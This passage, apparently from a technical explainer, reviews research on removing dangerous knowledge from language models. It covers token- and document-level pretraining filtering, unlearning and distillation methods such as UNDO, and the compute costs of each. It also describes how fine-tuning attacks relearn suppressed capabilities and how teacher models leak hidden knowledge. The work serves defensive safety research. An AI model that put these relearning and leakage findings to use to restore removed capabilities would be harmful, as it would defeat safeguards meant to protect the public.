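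Filtering is less effective for a model that can search the web, because it removes only what the model can recall unaided. It matters most when the information is hard to find or finding it requires expertise, and adds little when a search can find it in seconds.

The filter's keyword list came from the same collection of papers as the WMDP questions, so the filter is well matched to this test and could do worse on dangerous knowledge that the collection doesn't cover. The questions measure recall of facts, and a model's score is weak evidence of whether it could plan an experiment or work out why one had failed. All the models were text-only and had no instruction training. The result also doesn't extend to propensities, since filtering out toxic text has not given models the same durable protection.

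### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter keeps or discards whole documents, even though a news story about farming may contain one sentence on disease. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested filtering individual tokens instead, on models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They tried to remove medical knowledge but keep biology, as a stand-in for the harder problem of removing weapons knowledge but keeping related science. In their corpus of educational web pages, about 77% of documents contained some medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only half of the tokens in those were medical.

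Token filtering works in two ways. Loss masking leaves the text as it is but takes the medical tokens out of the training loss:

L = −Σ m_t × log p(x_t | earlier tokens)

Here x_t is the token at position t, and m_t is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. With masking, the model reads medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a blank placeholder, so the model never reads it. Masking keeps sentences coherent, but the model may learn something about medical tokens from using them as context. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

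Filtering requires deciding which tokens are medical, and hand-labelled tokens are scarce. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning. They chose 600 medical features in an existing 9-billion-parameter model and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the features, so that it covered all of a phrase like "insert the catheter". Labelling an entire corpus this way would take far too much computation, so they labelled a sample of about 8 million tokens and trained a small classifier on it.

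The classifier consists of two 224-million-parameter models, one reading forwards and one backwards, because the meaning of a word such as "virus" may depend on the words that follow. Labelling the corpus takes only forward passes, so it would add roughly 8% to the compute needed to train the 1.8-billion-parameter model, and about 0.2% for a 70-billion-parameter model. However, the classifier has to read every token and can't skip most documents as the keyword list does.

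To compare token and document filtering, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models at many filter settings, discarding between 3% and 50% of tokens. When the two methods harmed medical prediction equally, token filtering harmed biology prediction less. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores in other subjects hardly changed, except for a small loss in biology, the subject closest to medicine.

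A developer may also want the model to decline medical questions. After the same refusal training, the model trained with token removal refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and hardly ever refused ordinary requests, although a model that knows no medicine might be expected to have trouble recognising medical questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily learn to separate text like its training data from text unlike it. The same models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, which fits that explanation.

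### The 7,000-fold slowdown

Rathi and Radford are best known for a single figure, a 7,000-fold compute slowdown on medicine for the largest model trained with token removal. To calculate it, they first trained unfiltered models of several sizes and fitted a line relating compute C to the loss on medical text:

L = A × C^(−α)

They then took a filtered model, trained with compute C_filtered, and found how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss. The slowdown is the ratio of the two:

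slowdown = C_filtered / C_matched

A 7,000-fold slowdown means the filtered model predicts medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30-fold.

These ratios are easier to picture as model sizes. In this series, training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grows with the square of model size. A 30-fold slowdown means that the document-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, does about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model with 330 million. A 7,000-fold slowdown lowers the equivalent to about 22 million. The smallest model in the series has 61 million, so the 7,000 figure appears to depend on extending the fitted line beyond the models that Rathi and Radford trained. The true figure could be quite different, but it would still be far above 30.

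The slowdown also grew with model size. Suppose that filtered models follow a line of their own, L = B × C^(−β), where β is smaller than α because they improve more slowly on medicine. Then

slowdown = (B/A)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α)

If β were half of α, a hundredfold increase in compute would make the slowdown ten times as large. This is what Rathi and Radford mean when they write that filtering gets more effective with scale. Larger filtered models fall further behind unfiltered models of the same size, but they still get better at medical text and may have more medical knowledge than smaller ones.

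### Why a slowdown is not resistance to fine-tuning

The slowdown measures how little the model knows when the developer releases it. The amount of training an attacker needs to teach it the missing knowledge is a different quantity, and it is much smaller.

Rathi and Radford measured resistance to relearning separately. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers, using the learning rate that worked fastest for that model, and counted the tokens it needed to match the unfiltered model's loss. Glarou and Jaggi later adopted the same measure. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as a model unlearned with RMU, the loss-masked model 3 times as many, and the token-removal model 13 times as many, which are useful gains but far below 7,000 times.

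RMU was by far the most effective method when judged by loss on medical text before fine-tuning, but it was also the quickest to undo. Its initial loss was 10.73, about three times that of the token-removal model and close to the 11.5 that uniform guessing over the whole vocabulary would give. That loss fell steeply within a few steps of fine-tuning.

Filtered models relearn faster than the slowdown might suggest because the attacker doesn't have to train a model from scratch. A filtered model has already learned English, biology and chemistry, which make up much of what it needs to read a medical paper. The fine-tuning text is also all medical, whereas medicine was only a small part of the original corpus. The 7,000 figure compares two models' entire training runs, which were mostly on other subjects.

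As the models grew, the slowdown from filtering increased, but the fine-tuning needed to restore medical knowledge became a smaller share of the original training compute. That share fell faster for RMU than for filtering, so filtering's advantage widened.

The factor of 1.5 for document filtering is much smaller than the factor of more than ten reported by O'Brien and colleagues, who also filtered whole documents. The studies differ in too many ways to establish why, but the target and the filter probably both matter. Medicine is a broad subject that models may relearn quickly from general medical papers, while answering the WMDP questions requires specific facts. O'Brien and colleagues also set their keyword list to catch almost everything, which produced many false alarms. Rathi and Radford's document classifier balanced the two kinds of error, so it probably let more through. The studies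 also measured recovery differently, one by the loss on medical text and the other by correct answers to questions. A single multiplier for the robustness of filtering is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test it came from.

### How much do labelling errors matter?

Real filters make mistakes, and dangerous knowledge may be harder to label than medicine. Rathi and Radford tested this by flipping a random share of their classifier's labels. Their best classifier agreed with the reference labels 89% of the time, so flipping 5% of its labels raises the error from 11% to about 15%:

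1 − (0.89 × 0.95) − (0.05 × 0.11) ≈ 0.15

Small increases like this made filtering much less effective. They had the largest effect when the labels were good to begin with, and less effect as the labels got worse.

One remedy is to make the filter more aggressive. A poor classifier that discards half of all tokens will remove much harmless text, but it will also remove nearly all of the medical text, and a large enough model can learn the other subjects from what remains. In models of up to 521 million parameters, more aggressive filtering gave a better trade-off between medicine and everything else as the models grew, but it also made every model somewhat worse overall. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri and Duchi, 2026), which studied filtering for quality rather than safety, found that large models with enough training benefit even from text that developers usually discard as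 poor. If compute is plentiful and text is scarce, as in those experiments, discarding half the corpus could therefore hurt performance considerably.

Another remedy is to make better use of labels that are easy to produce. Rathi and Radford trained a token classifier on labels for whole sentences or documents, and it filtered only slightly worse than one trained on labels for each token. They also used a tiny classifier to label the training data for a larger one. The larger classifier was more accurate than the tiny one when classifying tokens, but less accurate when classifying documents. A developer with only rough labels therefore has another reason to filter tokens rather than whole documents.

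### Larger models and other fields

The largest models in the two studies have 6.9 billion and 1.8 billion parameters, well below the size of leading models. Rathi and Radford note that the trend could reverse if a sufficiently capable model can learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses, or from a handful in its prompt. Their results show no sign of this, but cover too small a range of model sizes to rule it out.

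Filtering has also become the usual safeguard for models trained on biological sequences instead of text. The developers of Evo 2, which models DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Other researchers later fine-tuned it on such genomes and improved some of the abilities the developers had hoped to prevent. Nobody can tell how much the filtering achieved, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) aims to make that comparison for proteins by training models of several sizes on data with different levels of filtering and measuring the compute needed to restore what each one lost.

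Commercial developers filter their pretraining data but publish little about it. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed disclosures from several leading developers and found that none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or whether the filtering had worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more specific about what was removed. Beam's developers filtered sexual content and sensitive personal information out of the pretraining data, but left filtering for specific harms until future models.

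## How does partial retraining by noise and distillation work?

Filtering the training data can't help a developer who has already trained a model on unfiltered data. Lee and colleagues start with the trained model, suppress the unwanted capability by ordinary unlearning, and then use the suppressed model as the teacher for a student model. The student can start from random weights, which takes about as many training steps as the original run, or from a damaged copy of the teacher, which can take fewer.

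### Starting from random weights

Unlearn-and-Distill is the version in which the student model starts from random weights. GradDiff, MaxEnt or RMU first makes the original model perform badly on the forget set. The student, which has the same architecture, then learns to reproduce the suppressed model's output probabilities on the original model's training text. That text still contains all the Korean or multiplication to be forgotten, and nobody has to label it.

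Only the forget and retain sets need labels. Lee and colleagues say these make up less than 0.01% of the pretraining data in the language setting. The batch sizes and step counts they list for GradDiff and MaxEnt allow for up to about 0.08%, but either figure is a tiny share of the corpus.

They then gave the suppressed models, the students and the filtered baseline the same relearning test as in the oracle-matching experiment, again at ten learning rates. The student relearned more slowly than the suppressed model it had copied for all three unlearning methods in both settings, and in some cases its relearning curve was close to the filtered baseline's. This was true both for the most successful attack at each point in the test and for the average over the learning rates.

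The weakest result was for the student distilled from the RMU teacher in arithmetic. It relearned more slowly than its teacher but fell well short of the baseline. Lee and colleagues suggest this was because the RMU teacher had more of the unwanted skill for its student to copy than the MaxEnt teacher did (6.8% accuracy against 1.3%), and less of the wanted one (62% against 80%).

This explanation is reasonable but may be incomplete. RMU also had the worst trade-off in the language experiment. Even its gentlest setting raised the loss on English to 5.46 and the loss on Korean only to 7.3, both much worse than MaxEnt's results. Yet the paper describes only the arithmetic result as weak.

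### Starting from a damaged copy

UNDO replaces the random student with a damaged copy of the suppressed model. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Suppress the capability with a standard unlearning method, and keep the result as the teacher.
2. Copy the teacher, and change every weight in the copy by the formula below.
3. Train the copy to reproduce the teacher's output probabilities. Stop when it reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or after one epoch (a single pass through the pretraining data), whichever comes first.

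damaged weight = (1 − α) × suppressed weight + α × β × random noise

The mixing coefficient α runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much of the old weight disappears. The noise scale β sets the size of the random number that takes its place. That number comes from Xavier initialisation, a standard way of choosing starting weights, which draws from the range

±√(6 / (inputs + outputs))

where the inputs and outputs are those of the layer in question. For a layer joining 320 units to 1,280, sizes that occur in the small language model, the range is about ±0.061. Parameters that form a simple list instead of a grid, such as biases, only shrink and receive no noise.

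Take a weight of 0.12 and a noise draw of −0.05, with β at 0.1, the value in the main experiments:

α = 0.2: 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.1 × (−0.05) = 0.095

α = 0.8: 0.2 × 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.1 × (−0.05) = 0.020

Almost all of the change comes from shrinking the weight. The noise contributes −0.001 in one case and −0.004 in the other, and the weight keeps its sign in both. If β were 1, the second result would be −0.016, and the weight's sign would flip.

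The shrinking comes from shrink-and-perturb, a technique Ash and Adams (2020) proposed so that a network already trained on some data could learn from new data as well as a fresh network would.

At α = 0, the formula returns the suppressed weights unchanged, whatever the value of β. The student already matches its teacher, so distillation has nothing to correct and the result is plain unlearning. At α = 1 and β = 1, none of the old weights remain and the student starts as an ordinary untrained network, as in Unlearn-and-Distill. At α = 1 and β = 0, every weight would be zero, which normally prevents training. The main experiments used α values no higher than 0.8, so at least a fifth of each old weight remained.

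Shrinking every weight by the same factor damages a model, even though the weights keep their proportions, because the effect compounds from layer to layer. In a plain chain of 14 layers, as many as these small models have, multiplying every weight by 0.8 leaves 0.8¹⁴ of the output, or about 4%. Real language models rescale the signal between layers and carry part of it past each layer unchanged, so the damage is smaller, but they still need repair.

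Shrinking can also slow relearning. In the earlier invented network with two weights, a = 5 and b = 0, one training step changes the output by ηa²y. Shrinking with α = 0.8 and no noise reduces a to 1 and leaves b at zero. The output is still zero and matches the teacher's, so distillation changes neither weight. A relearning step now changes the output by ηy instead of 25ηy. With α = 0.2, a falls only to 4 and the step is still 16ηy. In a real network, a weight like a probably also supports skills the developer wants to keep. Distillation would then partly restore that weight, making the unwanted skill somewhat easier to relearn.

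Tests on the language models support this emphasis on shrinking. Lee and colleagues tried four noise scales, from 0.05 to 1, at each of four values of α. Changing α affected robustness much more than changing β did, and it also accounted for most of the difference in repair time. Noise at the standard scale helped mainly when α was only 0.1. In their experiments on Gemma-2-2B, a published model with about 2 billion parameters, they set β to zero and used only shrinking.

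The developers also tried spreading the damage over several rounds, with some repair after each. For the same total damage, a single round led to faster repair, though they didn't study this thoroughly.

### What the repair restores

The stopping rule compares the student with its teacher, which unlearning has already weakened. In arithmetic, the MaxEnt teacher answers 79.5% of addition and subtraction problems correctly, so a student that stops at 95% of that accuracy could answer as few as 75.5%. In English, the same 5% tolerance would let the loss rise from 4.99 to about 5.24.

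The rule also relies only on the retain evaluation. UNDO damages every weight, including those behind abilities the evaluation doesn't cover, so a student could meet the target on addition and still be worse at something nobody tested. For the same reason, the distillation text has to cover everything the developer wants to keep. The original pretraining corpus is the obvious choice, but an outside researcher may not have it. For Gemma-2-2B, Lee and colleagues made a substitute from 35% educational web pages, 35% Wikipedia, 29% examples of instructions and answers, and 1% questions and answers from Wikipedia.

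*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a later essay by one of the method's developers, argues that robust removal requires damage, because removing one capability means rebuilding structure that others share, but that damage does not guarantee robustness. The amount of damage needed probably depends on the model's size, the length of its training and the capability being removed. A value of α that works on a small arithmetic model is therefore only a starting point for a larger one, and the developer still has to run a relearning test after the repair.

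### Why a student can miss what its teacher hides

At each position in the text, a language model gives every token a score z, then converts the scores into probabilities. The distillation loss L pushes the student's score for token a by an amount that depends on

∂L/∂z_a = p_student(a) − p_teacher(a)

Distillation lowers a token's score when the student gives it a higher probability than the teacher does, and raises the score when the student's probability is lower. Ordinary pretraining follows the same rule, but with a target of 1 for the actual next token and 0 for the rest, so training on a Korean sentence makes its continuation more likely.

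On Korean text, a MaxEnt teacher gives every token in the vocabulary almost the same probability, about 0.000004, so the correct next token gets no higher a target than any other. The student still processes the Korean text as context, but it learns almost nothing from these targets about how Korean continues. The teacher's weights may still contain everything needed to write Korean, but a student initialized with random weights doesn't inherit them.

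*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* speculates that a new network mostly interpolates between the examples it has seen. If the teacher's outputs show only wanted behaviour, a hidden capability may lie outside the range that the student learns to cover. The essay also cites research on subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated data. This happened only when the student and teacher had started from the same weights.

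That is reassuring for Unlearn-and-Distill, but less so for UNDO, whose student starts as a copy of its teacher with shrunken weights. When α is low, the repair might bring back traits that the teacher's outputs don't openly show. A developer can't use a relearning test to distinguish this from knowledge that survived in the damaged weights, although the practical result for the developer is the same.

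### When the capability leaks

The method depends on the teacher's outputs not revealing the suppressed knowledge, and accuracy is a poor measure of that. Suppose a suppressed model completes "6 × 7 =" with 41 at a probability of 30%, 42 at 20%, and every other number at under 1%. Its top answer is wrong, so a test of accuracy counts the suppression as a success. But the model still gives 42 a far higher probability than any number except 41, and distillation trains the student to reproduce those probabilities.

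Leaks can also occur on harmless text. Addie Foote, one of the method's developers, gives the example of a developer who wants to remove a model's knowledge that a company has a data centre in location y. The developer deletes every sentence that mentions this data centre from the distillation text, but uses the original model as the teacher. The remaining text includes a harmless sentence about the company's data centre in location z. The teacher has learned both locations, so when it predicts the location in that sentence, it gives a high probability to y as well as z.

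Suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 0.6 to z and 0.3 to y. Pretraining on the sentence would set a target of 1 for z and 0 for y. Distillation instead sets a target of 0.3 for y, so the student learns the fact from a sentence that doesn't contain it. A filter that checks only the text cannot detect this, because the fact is in the teacher's probabilities.

The developers report two preliminary experiments in which they filtered the distillation text. When they removed the forget examples from TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple language, the student still performed well on the forget set. When they removed the Korean text in the language setting, the filtering worked. They think the results differed because the contexts are more similar in TinyStories. A story with the unwanted element can begin the same way as a story without it, so the teacher's predictions on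 permitted stories reveal what it would write in the others, whereas Korean is rarely a likely continuation of an English sentence.

Weapons knowledge is probably closer to the TinyStories case, because dangerous biology shares most of its vocabulary and many of its contexts with ordinary biology. If so, a developer who plans to distil would need to change the teacher model as well as the text used for distillation.

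### Is an unlearned teacher just a filter?

Fabien Roger, co-author with Deeb of the test built from independent facts, questioned how much an unlearned teacher adds to filtering. In a public discussion with the developers, he argued that a model treated with RMU behaves roughly like this:

output = noise, if the text looks harmful; otherwise the original model's output

On this view, the unlearned model contains an implicit classifier. Distilling it would then have about the same effect as distilling the original model but adding noise, or skipping training, on passages that a classifier flags. A developer could train an explicit classifier on the same small set of labelled examples and apply it to the whole corpus, so unlearning would not reduce the labelling needed either.

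The remaining advantage is that using one model as both teacher and classifier saves compute. The saving is modest, because a separate classifier as large as the teacher would add only 2 operations per parameter per token to the 8 that distillation already takes. The token classifiers that Rathi and Radford used were far smaller than the models a leading developer trains. Roger also suggested attaching a classifier to the teacher, which would reuse most of the teacher's computation.

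The design of RMU gives this argument some support. Its retain term keeps the model's activations on the retain set close to their original values, so its outputs on similar text should hardly change. Lee and colleagues also ran into something like an implicit classifier when they applied unlearning to WMDP. With the benchmark's own texts, several methods reached a low training loss but did not carry over to the test questions, so if unlearning does act as a classifier, it can be a bad one. The researchers suspected that the forget and retain texts differed in many irrelevant ways, which let the methods distinguish them without isolating the dangerous knowledge. They therefore used a language model to turn both sets into questions and answers, which removed most of those differences.

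The developers replied that an unlearned model does more than alternate between producing noise and behaving like the original model. Foote accepted that it probably produces noise on harmful text, but expected the small changes in its predictions on harmless text to matter a lot. She thought unlearning followed by distillation corresponds to filtering followed by ordinary pretraining, where there is no teacher to leak anything. Filtering followed by distillation from the original model is a different procedure, as the data-centre example shows.

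The developers also argued that unlearning is easier to steer than filtering. A developer can adjust the suppression until the model behaves as intended, and only then distill it. With a filter, the developer can't see the effect until the new model has finished training, and a dangerous capability may come from a combination of documents that each look harmless. Roger replied that good behaviour on a test is not enough evidence. A suppressed model might refuse to help with a weapon but still predict the relevant pretraining text accurately, and the student would learn from those predictions. The developer would have to check the predictions too, and could check a classifier's decisions just as easily.

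In the data-centre example, Foote's argument holds only if unlearning lowers the probability of location y even in the harmless sentence about location z. Roger expected, with only about 60% confidence, that an RMU model would leave that probability almost unchanged, so the unlearned teacher would leak the fact just as the original does.

In another TinyStories experiment, the developers used unlearning to suppress a small model's ability to tell stories involving trees, then distilled it into a small student. The student was vulnerable to relearning, which they say would not have happened with filtered training data. They take this as evidence that distilling an unlearned model can differ from filtering, and it does show that the procedure can fall short of pretraining on filtered text. But the result also fits Roger's prediction, since an unlearned teacher that still leaks on permitted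 stories would produce the same failure.

Neither side had run the experiment that could settle the question. A researcher would first measure how far the unlearned model's probabilities differ from the original's on text that the unlearned model does not scramble, then train two students on the same corpus. One student would copy the unlearned model. The other would copy the original, except that its target would be noise wherever the unlearned model produces noise. If both students relearned the removed knowledge at the same speed, Roger would be right, and the choice between the methods would depend on cost and convenience. If the first student relearned more slowly, the small differences on harmless text would be helping to make the removal robust.

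The answer could also depend on the unlearning method. In the language and arithmetic experiments, GradDiff and MaxEnt used ordinary prediction loss as their retain term, which rewards accuracy on the retain set but doesn't require the model to keep its original probabilities. Compared with RMU, these methods therefore allow more of the changes on harmless text that Foote had in mind.

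## How much robustness does each share of retraining compute buy?

In UNDO, the damage setting α determines both how much compute the repair takes and how robust the removal is. To measure how robustness changes with compute, Lee and colleagues ran the method at eleven values of α from 0.1 to 0.8, with the noise scale β fixed at 0.1. Every run started from the model they had suppressed with MaxEnt. They used five random seeds and plotted the median robustness share against the compute fraction.

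### The measured curve

Robustness rises roughly linearly with retraining compute in the language setting, and faster at first in arithmetic. In the version published at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, Lee and colleagues report that UNDO at its strongest setting matched the filtered baseline's robustness with 60–80% of the baseline's compute. In the public discussion of the method, Roger estimated from the middle of the curve that about 30% of the compute gives 50% of the robustness. Bruce Lee, the paper's first author, used the same figures in his reply.

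These readings are consistent with each other. A straight line from zero through the middle point gains about 1.7 percentage points of robustness for each percentage point of compute, and reaches the baseline at 60% compute. On such a line, the second half of the robustness takes as much compute as the first, so a developer would not get most of the benefit from a small share of the compute, at least in the language setting.

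Arithmetic needs more damage than language before robustness improves meaningfully. Korean became noticeably harder to relearn at α = 0.2, while multiplication and division showed meaningful gains only from α = 0.55. The arithmetic curve still starts more steeply because it plots robustness against compute, not damage, and the arithmetic model is quick to repair. At α = 0.6, the repair took about 20% of the pretraining corpus in arithmetic and about 35% in language. Light damage to the arithmetic model therefore seems to take little compute to repair but add little robustness, with most of the gain coming over a narrow range of α at a moderate amount of compute.

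Changing the noise scale β had much less effect on both robustness and repair time, so it didn't offer a way to get the same robustness with less retraining. We would expect this if wanted and unwanted skills share weights, because UNDO shrinks all the weights by the same proportion and can't weaken one skill without weakening the others.

### What half the robustness means

The curve uses the strong relearning test from the oracle-matching experiment, with 500 steps at the best of ten learning rates. In arithmetic, the test uses 2 million tokens, which is about 2% of the text used to train the baseline and a larger share than in the language test. Even the filtered baseline, which had never trained on multiplication or division, reached about 50% accuracy on them.

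In arithmetic, a model with a robustness share of 1 therefore gets about half the problems right after the test. The original model scored 87% before unlearning. If unlearning alone lets accuracy return to that level, a share of 0.5 means the attacker still ends up with a model that gets about 68% of the problems right.

The share also measures performance rather than how much training an attacker needs. Suppose, as an invented example, that relearning lowers the loss by a fixed amount each time the attacker doubles the number of steps, and that a model with unlearning alone ends the test where the filtered baseline would be after 64 times as much training, which is six doublings. A model with a robustness share of 0.5 is halfway between them in loss, so it is three doublings ahead of the baseline, and its head start is 8-fold instead of 64-fold. Real relearning curves also tend to flatten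 with time, so "half the robustness" can mean that the attacker needs much more training than with unlearning alone, but still much less than learning from scratch would take.

### Counting the teacher's work

The compute fraction counts training steps, not operations. In arithmetic, a distillation step took about a third more computation than a pretraining step because it included the teacher's forward pass. In language, it took about a fifth less because it processed less text. Lee and colleagues don't correct for these differences, so the table gives a rough estimate based on their settings.

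| Compute fraction in steps | In operations, arithmetic | In operations, language |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 24% |
| 60% | 80% | 48% |
| 80% | 107% | 64% |

In arithmetic, matching the baseline would take 80–107% of the baseline's computation, so there might be no saving. In language, the saving would be larger than the step counts suggest. The paper gives a single range of 60–80% for both settings, so the table applies each correction to both ends.

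The estimate leaves out the initial unlearning, which is too brief to matter. It also leaves out any trial runs a developer needs to choose α, which could add a lot of compute because each trial requires its own repair. The teacher is the same in every trial, so a developer could save its outputs and reuse them, but the complete outputs for a billion tokens of text would fill about 500 terabytes, at 256,000 probabilities per token and two bytes per probability.

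### When each model stops training

The stopping rule also favours UNDO. The repair can end once the student comes within 5% of its teacher on the retain set, while the filtered baseline trains to the end of its schedule. A fairer comparison would also stop the filtered model early, at the same retain score as the student.

Lee and colleagues don't report such a model, but a simple assumption gives some idea of what it would cost. Suppose the loss on English falls in proportion to steps^(−k). A filtered model then reaches a loss 5% above its final value after a share of its training equal to

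1.05^(−1/k)

This is 61% for k = 0.1 and 78% for k = 0.2. The exponents are only illustrative, since the true value depends on the model and on how far its training has gone. Still, a developer could perhaps train a filtered model to match the student's English with about as much compute as UNDO uses at its strongest setting. That model would never have seen any Korean, so the developer wouldn't need a relearning test to check whether the removal had worked.

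This objection is weaker lower down the curve. On the same assumptions, a filtered model stopped after 30% of its training would have a loss 13% to 27% above its final value, so it wouldn't be a substitute for a student repaired to within 5%. If partial retraining saves compute in these experiments, it is more likely to do so in the middle of the curve, where the developer accepts less robustness, than at the top.

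### Comparison with cheaper defences

Lee and colleagues also compared UNDO with methods that take far less compute. SAM and RepNoise are meant to make fine-tuning more durable. UNDIAL is a form of distillation that trains a model to match its own outputs, adjusted to suppress the unwanted material, but unlike UNDO it doesn't damage the weights first. They tried eight settings each for SAM and RepNoise, and twelve learning rates each for UNDIAL and plain unlearning.

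For UNDO, they fixed α at 0.6 and stopped the repair at eight tolerances from 5% to 33%, which gave models with different balances between robustness and retained performance. They then compared all the methods before relearning and after 40 and 500 steps of it.

GradDiff and MaxEnt deteriorated rapidly once fine-tuning began, and SAM and RepNoise lost much of their protection in the longer test. UNDO kept a better balance than any of them in both the shorter and longer tests and came close to the filtered baseline. It also did better than UNDIAL, as expected from the oracle-matching experiment.

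The comparison considers retained performance but doesn't equalise compute. In the language setting, the MaxEnt run that SAM and RepNoise build on used at most 1.6 million tokens, while the UNDO repair used between 200 million and 700 million. (The range is wide because the paper describes the 35% figure as a share of the corpus but takes it from a curve measured in steps.) UNDO therefore processed more than a hundred times as much text as MaxEnt. The result shows that the extra compute provides robustness that the methods that use less compute don't provide at their usual length, but not which method would give more robustness for the same compute.

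Running the low-compute methods for longer probably would not have made them robust. Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that it destroyed the model's accuracy on the retained questions, and they still recovered the forgotten facts. But SAM and RepNoise work differently from RMU, so a comparison at equal compute would be more convincing than an analogy with RMU.

### A test on a published model

Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, which Google had trained on 2 trillion tokens, and measured unwanted knowledge with WMDP. In separate experiments on biology and cybersecurity, they suppressed the knowledge with MaxEnt or RMU, then applied UNDO with α = 0.25 and no noise.

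The relearning tests varied the learning rate and the format and length of the fine-tuning text. The researchers ran every version of the test on UNDO, but only the most promising ones on all the random seeds of every method. If this biased the comparison, it was probably against UNDO, which had more chances to fail.

UNDO made both unlearning methods more resistant to relearning in both subjects, but it lowered the model's score on MMLU, the broad exam, by an average of 4.88%. The paper doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or a share of the original score. Points are more likely, because the paper elsewhere lists a fall from 55% to 49% at α = 0.25, which is 6 points but 11% of the original score.

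After allowing for this loss, UNDO had no clear lead. In biology, it achieved one of the best balances between robustness and general knowledge, but other methods did about as well. In cybersecurity, it was competitive. On these results alone, a developer would have little reason to use distillation, since RepNoise and SAM offered a similar balance for less work.

Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker result to a lack of compute and to not having Gemma's original training text. Their repair used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the original corpus. Heavier damage was impossible to repair with so little:

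| α | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

MMLU questions have four options, so a model would score 25% by guessing. At α = 0.6, the setting that worked well in the small models, the repaired Gemma model had no measurable general knowledge left.

The explanation is plausible. If the repair needed the same share of the corpus as in the language setting, it would take 35% of 2 trillion tokens, or 700 billion, about 2,300 times what the researchers used. Their WMDP runs each took around seven hours on one H200 processor. At the same speed, a repair of 700 billion tokens would take nearly two years on that processor, which is far beyond a small research team but well within the means of a large developer. The Gemma test is therefore little guide to what UNDO could achieve with a proper repair, and it isn't evidence that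 the curve from the small models holds for larger ones.

### Why did distillation take so long?

Distillation is often much faster than pretraining, because the teacher's probabilities contain more information than the single correct token. In the public discussion, Roger had expected it to take about 10% of the compute of pretraining, and he was surprised that a full distillation here took about as much as training the filtered baseline. A tenfold reduction would change the whole curve, and half the robustness might then take 3% of the compute instead of 30%.

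Foote was surprised too, and offered two tentative explanations. One was the temperature, a number T that divides the model's scores before they become probabilities:

p(a) = exp(z_a / T) / Σ exp(z_b / T)

If three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2% at a temperature (T) of 1, and 67%, 24% and 9% at T = 2. The higher temperature makes the teacher's ranking of the less likely tokens easier to learn from, which can speed up distillation. Lee and colleagues kept T at 1 throughout.

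Raising the temperature could also weaken the removal, because it gives more weight to less likely tokens, where a suppressed teacher can leak the right answer. A developer who raised the temperature to shorten the repair would need to check for leaks again.

Foote's other explanation was that the original models had trained too briefly. A short pretraining run makes the compute for any repair look large by comparison. The language baseline trained on about 10 tokens per parameter and the arithmetic baseline on about a third of a token per parameter, while Gemma-2-2B trained on roughly 1,000 tokens per parameter.

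Whether this helps a developer of a large model depends on how the repair scales, which the small experiments don't establish. The language repair at α = 0.6 took between 2 and 7 tokens per parameter. If a repair always needs about that much, Gemma-2-2B would need 4 to 14 billion tokens, or 0.2% to 0.7% of its original corpus. If the repair instead grows in proportion to the pretraining run, the same model would need 35% of the corpus, at least 50 times as much. The Gemma experiment doesn't show which estimate is closer because its repair used fewer tokens than either.

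The compute needed for the repair probably depends on more than the number of parameters, but rises more slowly than the amount of pretraining. A model trained for longer has learned more, so the repair has more to restore. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* makes the pessimistic argument that the compute needed for robust removal must be proportional to how much of the network's structure has to change. This is a reason to doubt that only the number of parameters matters, but it doesn't establish that the compute rises as fast as the amount of pretraining.

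The choice of Korean may also have increased the compute needed. Half of the text in the language distillation was Korean, on which the teacher's outputs were close to uniform. Training on that text keeps the student from learning Korean but does little to repair its English, while the filtered baseline trained only on English. Dangerous biology makes up a much smaller share of an ordinary corpus, so retraining to remove it would waste less compute.

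The small models also have an unusually large share of their parameters in the table that represents the tokens. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and 320 numbers for each, this table takes up about 82 million of the model's roughly 100 million parameters. UNDO shrinks the numbers in the table along with all the other parameters. The table is a smaller part of larger models, and these experiments don't show whether that makes the repair easier or harder.

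Foote warned against treating the percentages as fixed and thought they were more useful for comparing levels of damage. She expected large developers to have faster ways to distil. She also suggested using a smaller student, which would take less compute per step. UNDO would then need some changes, because the student could no longer be a damaged copy of its teacher. The developer would have to damage an existing smaller model instead.

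### Could one per cent of the compute be enough?

Roger called the UNDO results underwhelming. He had hoped such a method could achieve nearly perfect robustness with about 1% of pretraining compute, and he considered 30% for half the robustness "brutally expensive". Bruce Lee replied that the method did take a lot of compute, but that there had previously been no way to trade compute for robustness. Roger accepted this, though he still found the results surprisingly negative.

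Extending the straight line from the language setting down to 1% of the compute would give a robustness share of less than 2%, too small to be useful, but this extrapolation is unreliable so close to zero. The language baseline trained for about 1,200 steps and the arithmetic baseline for 1,000, so 1% would be 10 to 12 steps of distillation. Each repair begins with 50 warm-up steps, during which the learning rate gradually rises, so a 1% budget would run out before the learning rate reached its full value. To study this region properly, researchers would need a model with a much longer pretraining run, or at least a different schedule.

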